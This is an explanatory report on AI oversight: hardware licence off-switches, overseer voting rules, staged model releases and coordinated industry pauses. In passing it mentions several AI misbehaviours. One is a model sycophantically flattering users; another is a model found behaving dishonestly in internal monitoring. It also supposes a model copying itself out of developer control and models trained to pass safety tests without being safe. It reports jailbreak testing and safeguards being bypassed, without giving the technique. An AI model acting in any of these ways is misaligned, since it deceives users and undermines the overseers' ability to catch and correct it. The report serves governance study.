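1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
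2. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.
4. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block shuts off the circuit it controls.

Each block controls something essential, such as data routing, so an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie chose a switch that turns the chip off by default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

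The allowance counts operations instead of time, which avoids the problem of clocks. The issuer therefore knows how much more computing each chip can do, but not when it will stop. If a licence covers seven days of work at full speed, a chip that is busy half the time will run for 14 days.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. If somebody destroyed every copy of the issuer's signing key, the chips would never work again. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie recommends backing up the key in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to use it.

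Other proposals are less drastic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that may keep running at reduced capacity after its licence expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring licences only for particular actions, such as very large training runs, and granting them to developers that have passed an audit. This would suit a pause better than Petrie's basic switch, which would also shut down models customers are already using.

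None of these designs is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes built-in off-switches as technically plausible but says there is no working prototype. It cites an estimate that similar mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to be widely adopted. Licences that need the approval of several governments are still speculative. Nobody has settled what should happen if one of those governments doesn't respond, which is the same problem the five developers have with E.

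Updating the built-in software of existing chips would be quicker. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect it could be ready within a year but rate its tamper resistance as low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it very unlikely to withstand tampering by a state, although security cameras around the chips might help. Chips can check a licence without an internet connection, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), but those already in circulation will stay in use for years.

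American legislation is moving towards tracking chips rather than licensing them. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and report suspected smuggling, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on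 Nvidia*. The March version that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. It would accept periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking, though neither method would let anyone switch a chip off.

Ansari considers the main objection to remote switches political. Whoever controls the licences could put pressure on every country that imports the chips, and even the international agency that inspects nuclear facilities can't shut those facilities down remotely. Dividing control among several governments would reduce this power. But more parties would then have to answer before a licence runs out, so an unresponsive government could stop chips in countries that have done nothing wrong.

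### How many overseers it should take to stop

If several overseers examine the same model, the pact has to say how many of them can stop it. Suppose there are five. Each one wrongly objects to 2% of safe models and recognises 70% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. If *p* is the probability that one overseer objects, the probability that at least *k* of the five do is the sum, from *i* = *k* to 5, of

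C(5, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(5 − *i*)

where C(5, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* overseers from five. Setting *p* to 0.02 gives the false alarms. Setting it to 0.7 gives the dangerous models that the rule stops, and it misses the rest.

| Objections needed to stop | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| Two of five | 0.4% | 3% |
| Three of five | Under 0.01% | 16% |
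| Five of five | Almost none | 83% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. If one objection is enough to stop a model, the overseers stop about 91 safe models and miss a dangerous one only about once in 8,000 reviews. If they need two objections, they stop about 4 safe models and miss 1 or 2 dangerous ones per 1,000. Requiring the second objection avoids about 60 false alarms for each additional dangerous model missed, so a single objection should be enough if missing a dangerous model is more than about 60 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That seems likely for a model that could cause a catastrophe, since a false alarm delays a safe model by only a few weeks. But with a review every month, there is a 70% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

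The assumption that overseers err independently matters more than the choice of rule. If all five rely on the same test, they are right or wrong together, and every rule in the table stops 2% of safe models and misses 30% of dangerous ones. In that case, having the overseers use different tests would help more than adding overseers.

### Restarting, and the abuse of a veto

A pact may make it easy to stop and hard to restart, for example by letting any one overseer stop the work but requiring all five to agree before it resumes. Overseers may then hesitate to call a stop because it could last for months, which would make the rule less cautious than it seems. If hesitation cut each overseer's chance of objecting to a dangerous model from 70% to 40%, the chance that all five let it through would rise from 0.2% to 7.8%. That risk is higher than if a stop required two objections but overseers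 didn't hesitate.

Requiring unanimity to restart also gives each overseer a second veto. Honest overseers would wrongly block a safe model in 9.6% of votes and could usually correct the mistake by reviewing the model again, but a dishonest overseer could block it forever. The temptation to do so is greatest if the developers hold the vetoes. A developer that wanted to hold back its rivals wouldn't have to lie, because a thorough search of any large model will probably find some fault.

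One solution is to treat a veto as a lease that expires. A single overseer could stop a model for 14 days if it stated its evidence, but would need a second overseer's support to extend the stop. Each overseer could stop a given model on its own only once, since otherwise it could file a new objection every two weeks. The drawback is that an overseer who is right might fail to convince anyone in time. If each of the other four overseers has a 30% chance of missing a real danger, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. That chance rises to 30% if all four use the same test.

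## Staged release of a model across several deployment channels

A staged release makes a model available to successively larger groups after training, usually through internal use, outside testing, limited access and then general access. Moving from one stage to the next requires approval at a review point, which developers often call a gate. An overseer can veto the release only at these gates, and the developer controls nearly all of them.

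### Who can hold a model at each gate

Staff at Anthropic used to get a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, Anthropic added a 24-hour review because a misaligned model might damage the company's own systems, according to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model). Only a small group could use the model during the review, while specialists ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including one that replayed a week of real coding requests offline. Research leaders then read the combined recommendation and lifted the restriction, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

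The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic found only by monitoring the model's later internal use. Much of that behaviour was rare and occurred in long tasks, so finding it would have taken far more transcripts than one day produced. A small test group also can't reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

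| Stage | Main evidence before it begins | Who can hold the model back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Tests during training, a short review | The developer's research leaders |
| Outside testing | The developer's own results | The developer |
| Limited access | Results from outside testers, monitored internal use | The developer |
| General access | All of the above, and tests of the safeguards | The developer, and a government with legal power to do so |

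Outside testers are missing from the last column because they normally only advise. Government bodies tested Mythos Preview for several kinds of danger, and Anthropic considered their results, but the company made the decision. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group of large developers. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice among its members and recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who build it, and settling in advance who decides what to do about the results.

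In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a stronger outside overseer, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would have to test the largest models for four risks, and the government could block or reverse a release.

### Rings, waiting times and rollback

Staged release comes from software engineering, where a faulty update can reach millions of people in seconds. Engineers install the new version for a small first group, often called a canary, and leave everyone else on the old one. If nothing goes wrong during a set waiting time, they extend the release to a larger group, or ring. If errors rise above a set limit, the system automatically halts the release and restores the old version (a rollback).

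Amazon's method is a common model for staged releases. AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2020) introduced a detailed account by the engineer Clare Liguori, and the software company Graphite quotes the typical waiting times. Amazon waits at least one hour after the first machine, 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group of regions. The longest wait comes early, when a fault can still do little damage. With six later groups, the minimum wait would total 25 to 37 hours.

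The system may also make a release fail-closed by requiring a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests, before continuing. Without that rule, a release could pass its waiting time on a quiet night because nobody had used it.

A staged release does the opposite of a barrier, because it keeps groups apart so that a problem in the first group doesn't affect the others. This protects the later groups only if somebody can recognise the problem in time.

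### What a clean first stage rules out

Suppose each use of a model fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A failure rate is ruled out with 95% confidence if it would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate that remains possible satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore about

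*p* = 3/*n*

| Uses without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000 | 2 |

The last row is a realistic target. Anthropic found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the outputs it monitored from early versions of Mythos Preview. If the true rate were 0.0002%, a first stage of 30,000 uses would have only a 6% chance of including a single case.

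The bound also holds only if someone notices every failure. If a monitor catches one failure in five, the bound becomes 15/*n*, and 30,000 apparently clean uses rule out only rates above 1 in 2,000.

The calculation doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because the first users are not a random sample of the later ones. A criminal is unlikely to be among 50 vetted partners and has good reason to wait for general access. Attackers' attempts also aren't independent, because attackers keep trying until something works and can then repeat or share it. Misuse could therefore rise from almost no cases to thousands in a day.

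Developers therefore pay people to attack the safeguards before release. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders for testing Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. They spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The formula can't convert 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak into a failure rate, because the next attacker may be more skilled or have a better idea.

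### A release that its first users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update.

OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Together, the changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. The updated model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

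OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back before paying users did.

A larger first group would not have helped, because the fault was flattery, which tends to earn thumbs-up ratings. A longer wait might have helped if it had given users time to tire of the flattery, though OpenAI doesn't say so. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while tests for faults such as deception mainly tracked progress. After the problem, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement,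 and would add a test phase for volunteers to give direct feedback.

### Keeping several channels in step

A company that serves one model through several channels has to use the same weights in each, with matching instructions to the model, rules for sending requests to servers, and safeguards. By 2025 Anthropic offered Claude through its own services, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, and ran it on three families of chips. The same weights can produce different text on two chips if the chips round numbers differently or the software chooses the next token differently, so rounding and token selection need to match too.

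Fable 5's safeguards, for example, include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps 30 days of data from all use of the model, including use through other companies' platforms, to detect attacks. Each deployment channel therefore needs the classifiers, the older model and the data storage before it opens. If one channel opened without the classifiers, people blocked on other channels could use that one instead.

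Each channel can open once it is complete, without waiting for the others. But before removing something the channels share, all of them must be ready. For example, Anthropic could not safely retire Opus 4.8 until every channel had another model to handle blocked requests.

In August 2025, three faults at Anthropic overlapped across these channels. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates.

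| Fault | Began | Extent | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to one model at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released on 4 September, complete on Anthropic's and Google's platforms by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on Google-designed chips put stray characters into answers | 25 August | Three models, on Anthropic's own interface only | Rolled back on 2 September |
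| New code for choosing tokens exposed an error in other software | 25 or 26 August | One model confirmed, two more possible, on Anthropic's own interface only | Rolled back on 4 September for the first model and 12 September for the second |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. The fix for the first fault took 30 days to release and 44 to reach Amazon's platform. Meanwhile, on 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had persistent trouble while others had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

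Anthropic was already releasing to small groups first. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

The 3/*n* bound doesn't help with a fault like the first one, because users complain about some answers even when everything works. Suppose they normally complain about 2% of answers, and a fault spoils 0.8%, half of which draw an extra complaint. The complaint rate rises to 2.4%. With 10,000 answers from each of the new and old versions, the difference would be about two standard errors, a common threshold for treating a difference as real, so engineers would have roughly an even chance of noticing it.

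The third fault surfaced in August, when engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a related error. They believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper error. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where they could catch faults that begin after release.

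### A change that skipped the stages

Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a gradual release system when it suffered an outage on 5 December 2025. Its engineers were using that system to let the network inspect larger web requests, which would protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off, since customers didn't depend on it. Cloudflare explains that they made this second change through a different system, which sends new settings to every server within seconds.

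The new setting triggered an error in an older part of the network's software. Websites began to fail at about 08:47 UTC, and Cloudflare reversed the change at 09:12, according to Cyber Daily. About 28% of applications were affected, according to InfoQ (2026). An instant settings change had also preceded a longer outage 17 days earlier, and Cloudflare was still reviewing the system responsible. Its remedy was to release settings changes in stages too, with checks and automatic rollback, and Cloudflare reported in spring 2026 that this work was complete.

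Google had a related failure on 12 June 2025. In the company's account, which Willison (2025) quotes, engineers had released new code region by region from 29 May, but the staged release did not test the faulty part because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. When that change came two weeks later, it reached every region within seconds. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports Google's view that a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on for one group at a time, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

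AI developers have such fast routes too. OpenAI used one when it changed GPT-4o's instructions on Sunday night, a day before it could begin restoring the old model. An emergency stop needs a fast route, but using one can be risky even when engineers are only turning something off, as they were at Cloudflare. A developer should therefore test its emergency stop in advance and allow only a few rehearsed changes to bypass the stages.

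### Mythos Preview: defenders first

The first group in a staged release usually tests the product on behalf of everyone else. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview for a different reason, which its *Project Glasswing* describes as giving defenders a head start. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability equally useful for repairing software and for attacking it. In April 2026 the company gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, for security work only. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans for a general release of this model but hoped to offer others like it once new safeguards existed.

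Anthropic chose to hold the model back. According to the system card, the company's safety policy did not require this.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The hard part was now verifying, reporting and repairing them, and finding a flaw gives defenders no advantage until someone repairs it. On 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. One company's restraint could therefore give defenders only as much time as its competitors needed to catch up.

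In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had the safeguards needed for general release. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards robust enough. They may have been nearly finished when Anthropic made the earlier statement, but outsiders could not tell how close release was. Anthropic staged access by type of user instead of by channel. Selected partners got the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) notes that Fable 5 appeared on Anthropic's own interface and several cloud platforms on the same day.

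Three days later, the US government intervened after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. It banned all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was narrow, that other public models could do the same work, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

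Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, with the cloud platforms to follow as soon as possible. The company said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic on the model (Fortune, 2026).

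Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before general release. Officials can then object before hundreds of millions of people have the model, when holding it back is much less disruptive.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours because customers never had the weights and sent their requests to machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model themselves, and the developer can't find and delete every copy. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute made this point about GPT-4o, saying that OpenAI could not have rolled it back if the model had been open.

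The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to exploit the fault will keep the old one. Classifiers that run alongside a model don't protect it either once someone else operates it, because that person can leave them out.

How much testing a release needs depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw it. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses and people use it a million times a day. If the developer withdraws it after three days, there will have been about 300 failures. If nobody can withdraw it and use continues at that rate for two years, there will be about 73,000. The Frontier Model Forum lists reversibility among the factors that determine when a developer should test. A developer that intends to publish weights could first offer the model through its own interface and watch how people use it. It could still withdraw the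 model during that period, but it wouldn't learn what people could do after retraining the model or removing its safeguards.

### Internal use continues

Anthropic staff kept using Mythos Preview while the company held it back from the public. They had already been using it widely for six weeks when Anthropic announced it in April. Holding back a model might speed up a developer's progress, since chips that aren't serving customers are available for research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not sped up its research enough to cross the threshold in its safety policy, which is two years of progress in one year, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

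An ordinary ban on release would not restrict a developer's internal use of a model, so some proposals add a legal waiting period before a developer may use a new model in its own research. The order of 12 June was an exception because it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and so restricted some internal use.

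## Pauses triggered by one developer's failed safety test

When a developer holds back a dangerous model, its competitors may be only months from building a similar one. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that when one developer's model fails a safety test, other developers should pause too. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and 93% that they should pause if they found any. Few people had worked out what the rest of the industry should do when one developer found such capabilities.

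### Five steps

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards, preferably under a third party's supervision.
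5. Developers resume work once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers stop training, including fine-tuning, and delay scheduled runs. They stop deploying the failed model and similar ones, and restrict access to similar models that customers already use. Developers cannot restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so participants should not publish the weights of frontier models. Developers also stop publishing related research, though Alaga and Schuett are less sure about this step.

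The list omits internal use. This omission mattered less in 2023, when models contributed little to developing their successors. Step 4 would isolate the failed model, but a competitor could keep using a similar model to write its own code throughout the pause.

Under this scheme, all developers continue until one reports a failed test, whereas under the first section's agreement between five developers and an auditor, nobody starts until all five have passed. A developer that never runs the tests, or hides the results, therefore doesn't trigger a pause. Once a pause has begun, a lack of reports prolongs it, because work resumes only when someone shows that it is safe. Requiring every developer to report each passed test by a set date would help detect missing tests and hidden failures before a pause, because a missing report would then be a warning.

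Since one failed test pauses every developer, the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If five developers each test four safe models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The developer whose model fails could pause alone while a second team repeats the test, and notify the others only if the model fails again. If the two tests' errors were independent, the chance of a false joint pause in a year would fall below 1%. However, waiting for the second test would delay warning the others about a real danger.

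### Four ways to run the scheme

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who coordinates the pause. The last column of the table follows from the powers each version gives the coordinator.

| Version | Who coordinates | Who ends the pause | If one developer does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, though developers publish their test results | Each developer for itself | The others can only guess, and the public can apply pressure |
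| Pausing agreement | The developers, with the one whose model failed notifying the rest | The developers together | It may owe a penalty, and its missing vote may keep the others from resuming |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor can check for itself, as far as its access allows |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | The regulator can investigate and fine it, within its own jurisdiction |

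Voluntary pausing is the easiest to start and the closest to what developers already do. It relies on outsiders reading the published results and objecting, so it works only if developers publish unflattering results and care about the reaction.

A pausing agreement is a contract with penalties and an independent arbitrator. Courts in many countries rarely force a company to perform a contract, so a developer could pay the penalty and carry on training. One missing vote in the joint decision to resume can keep every developer paused, as in two-phase commit. Alternatively, each developer could sign separately with an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which would make pausing a condition of membership.

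With a shared auditor, each developer lets the auditor test its models, tell the other developers if one fails, and decide when work resumes. Alaga and Schuett consider this version close to the best balance between usefulness and feasibility. In 2023 they thought only one organisation, ARC Evals (now METR), could do the job. Relying on a single auditor also creates a single point of failure. With several auditors, a failure found by any one of them would have to stop every developer, even though each auditor might use different tests and thresholds. Developers could also choose a lenient auditor, and auditors that depend on developers' fees would have a reason to be lenient.

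Legal requirements would bind developers that never volunteered, and an elected government would be accountable for the decision. Alaga and Schuett want such requirements eventually, but they expect them to take time and worry that developers would lobby to weaken them.

### What the scheme leaves undefined

The paper deliberately sets no threshold for failure, saying only that it should be high, because a pause is disruptive, but must still catch every dangerous model. These aims conflict even with a simple test. If a model fails by completing more than 30 of 100 hacking tasks, one that completes 28% of such tasks in the long run would still fail the test more than a quarter of the time by chance. A model that fails when skilled testers use good tools might also pass when the testers are hurried.

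If the threshold for resuming were also 30 tasks, random variation in the score of a model near that threshold could repeatedly pause and restart the whole industry. Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter standard for resuming, with harder and more varied tests. Under that standard, a model that failed by completing 31 tasks might have to score below 20, or have safeguards that fully block users from accessing the ability.

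"Similar" is harder to define. The paper mentions architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria without choosing among them. If developer B's model fails, a rule based on computing power would miss D, which has reached the same ability with a third of the computing power, and might stop E, whose larger model lacks the ability. The five developers could instead measure the ability directly by giving B's test to every existing model, but a model still in training may acquire it later. Comparing architectures or data would require rivals to disclose trade secrets, at least to an auditor.

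The definition also determines which developers benefit from a pause. A broad definition stops everyone and keeps the leader ahead, while a narrow one may stop only the leader and let the others catch up. Alaga and Schuett worry that leaders might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay competitors, and that developers that have fallen behind might trigger one to close the gap.

Deciding when C may resume is a further problem, because B's repairs are little evidence of whether C's model is safe. If C has to wait until B's model is safe, B controls when C restarts and may be in no hurry. C may resume long before B if it only has to pass the test with its own model. That seems the better condition for ending C's pause, provided that the auditor runs the test and B's investigation has not revealed a fault common to both models.

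### Objections and replies

*Coordinated Pausing* answers several objections, some more convincingly than others. One objection is that Chinese companies would catch up while American ones waited. Alaga and Schuett replied that pauses would be too short for that, that export controls limited China's access to chips, and that Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier models because they feared their government's reaction. The last reason has held up poorly. By November 2026, Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, and a three-month pause could use up half of a six-month lead.

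Another objection is that progress would jump when the pause ended, because developers could use the time to improve their methods on small models and then apply all the improvements at once to a large one. The proposed answer is to restrict capabilities research as well as training and release. But some safety techniques also make models more capable, so Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing available for safety work and capping the capability gains it may bring, which would require another threshold.

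Developers might also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. Keeping test questions secret and using long evaluations with human testers would make this harder. The paper relies on open evaluation and whistleblowers to stop developers from faking a dangerous result to trigger a pause. It argues that faking one would involve several teams, any of which might reveal it. That seems reasonable for outright fraud, but it helps less against a developer that honestly reports a marginal result at a convenient time.

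Repeated alarms could make people dismiss later ones, and a pause could give a false sense of security. Alaga and Schuett think the worry about false security is overblown, since experts already expect to need many safeguards. They acknowledge that the scheme's benefits are plausible but not supported by empirical evidence.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's research and policy arm, published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The most extreme of its three scenarios is full recursive self-improvement, in which the supply of computing power determines how fast AI systems improve. Anthropic wants the world to have the option to slow down or pause before that happens, and expects it would do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

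Under the 2023 scheme, all developers pause when one fails a safety test, whereas in the pause Anthropic discusses, each developer's decision depends on what the others do. Anthropic wants any pause to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but it proposed no answers and promised to organise discussions instead. It acknowledges that the trust and inspections needed for arms control treaties took decades to build, and that AI developers do not have that long.

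An offer of this kind is circular. Let *a* be 1 if developer A stops and 0 if it continues, and likewise for *b* to *e*. If A stops exactly when all the others do, then

*a* = *b* × *c* × *d* × *e*

and the other four offers have the same form. If any one of the five values is 0, all must be 0. Only two outcomes are therefore consistent with the offers: everyone stops, or everyone continues. Since all five are working now, they can go on working indefinitely without breaking a promise.

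Asking for proof in advance makes this worse. If each developer needs evidence that the others have stopped before it stops, none can begin, even if all five are willing. They could instead agree on a date. All five would stop on 1 March if all had signed by the end of February. Inspectors would check during the next two weeks, and any developer could resume if a check failed. With saved checkpoints, a failed attempt would delay each developer by about two weeks.

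A government could set the date for a pause and collect the signatures. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

One developer willing to pause first can also be enough to get the others to pause. Suppose A would pause alone, B would pause once one other developer had, C once two had, D once three had and E once four had. All five then pause in turn. If A instead needs one other to pause first, none of them pauses, even though the other four are as willing as before. Anthropic had moved in that direction. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* describes how the company revised its safety policy in early 2026 to drop a promise to pause on its own.

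Some critics doubt that the offer was meant seriously. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* calls the essay marketing disguised as a political call to action. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* mocks the idea of slowing down when, its analyst says, the whole American economy depends on AI. Fortune noted that the essay appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

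These criticisms concern motive, and a self-interested offer can still bind a company if its terms are clear. This offer is unclear because it names no trigger or adjudicator, so nobody could show that the company had broken its word. A company also risks little by promising to stop under conditions it may never expect anyone to meet. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run in November is better evidence of sincerity, because the company did not wait for its competitors, although outsiders had not seen the original schedule.

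### Filing responses in advance

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a way for developers to learn one another's intentions before a crisis. Large developers' safety policies already contain internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but they don't show how each company would respond to a safety problem at another. One published rule does mention competitors, but it works against a pause. Anthropic has noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards.

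Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would maintain.

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file an "if-then" plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
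3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. Participants rehearse the plans, and the panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Every filing would be dated and use the same format. If participants can read one another's plans, and know that the others can too, the plans become common knowledge. Mengesha cites experiments in which people played a game about avoiding a climate disaster. When players did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Participants could not learn from the filed plans where the real danger begins, but they would be less uncertain about what the others will do.

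The registry could also expose circular offers. If A files "we stop if B stops" and B files "we stop if A stops", a reviewer can see that neither will stop because each is waiting for the other. The reviewer could then ask for plans that depend on an outside event, such as "if the auditor confirms this capability, we stop within 24 hours". A cloud company could file a matching plan to suspend large training runs.

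To discourage empty promises, participants would post a bond that they lose if they fail to act. Good plans could also earn lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing. The bond might have to be very large. If continuing is worth $2 billion to a developer and it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the bond must exceed $4 billion to make stopping the better financial choice.

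Mengesha acknowledges that companies may file plans they can't or won't carry out, that the panel may choose the wrong scenarios, and that regulated companies may capture the panel. Participants might also mistake a filed plan for preparation. The smallest useful version needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so it could start in one country or among a few companies. It would coordinate expectations but would not by itself oblige anyone to pause.

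### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products.

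The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is arranged. If each developer decides alone to pause, the risk is low, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. An agreement to pause carries the most risk, because a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output and refuse to consider safety justifications. A shared auditor is easier to defend because each developer signs its own contract, but one developer's failed test still reduces another's output. If a statute required the pause, most of the risk would disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

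The features that make a pause work also make an antitrust violation easier to prove. A plaintiff has to show that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Signed commitments, a duty to notify competitors, inspections and penalties for leaving are all evidence of this. Developers could solve the circularity of conditional offers by signing a dated agreement, but that document would be the main evidence against them.

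*Coordinated Pausing* suggests ways to reduce the legal risk. Developers could each commit to pausing without discussing it, and could report a dangerous capability without mentioning their own plans or encouraging others to stop. But then developer A would learn that developer B had found a danger without learning whether B had stopped, which is what A needs to know. Sending notices through an auditor avoids some of this difficulty. *Coordinated Pausing* warns that EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

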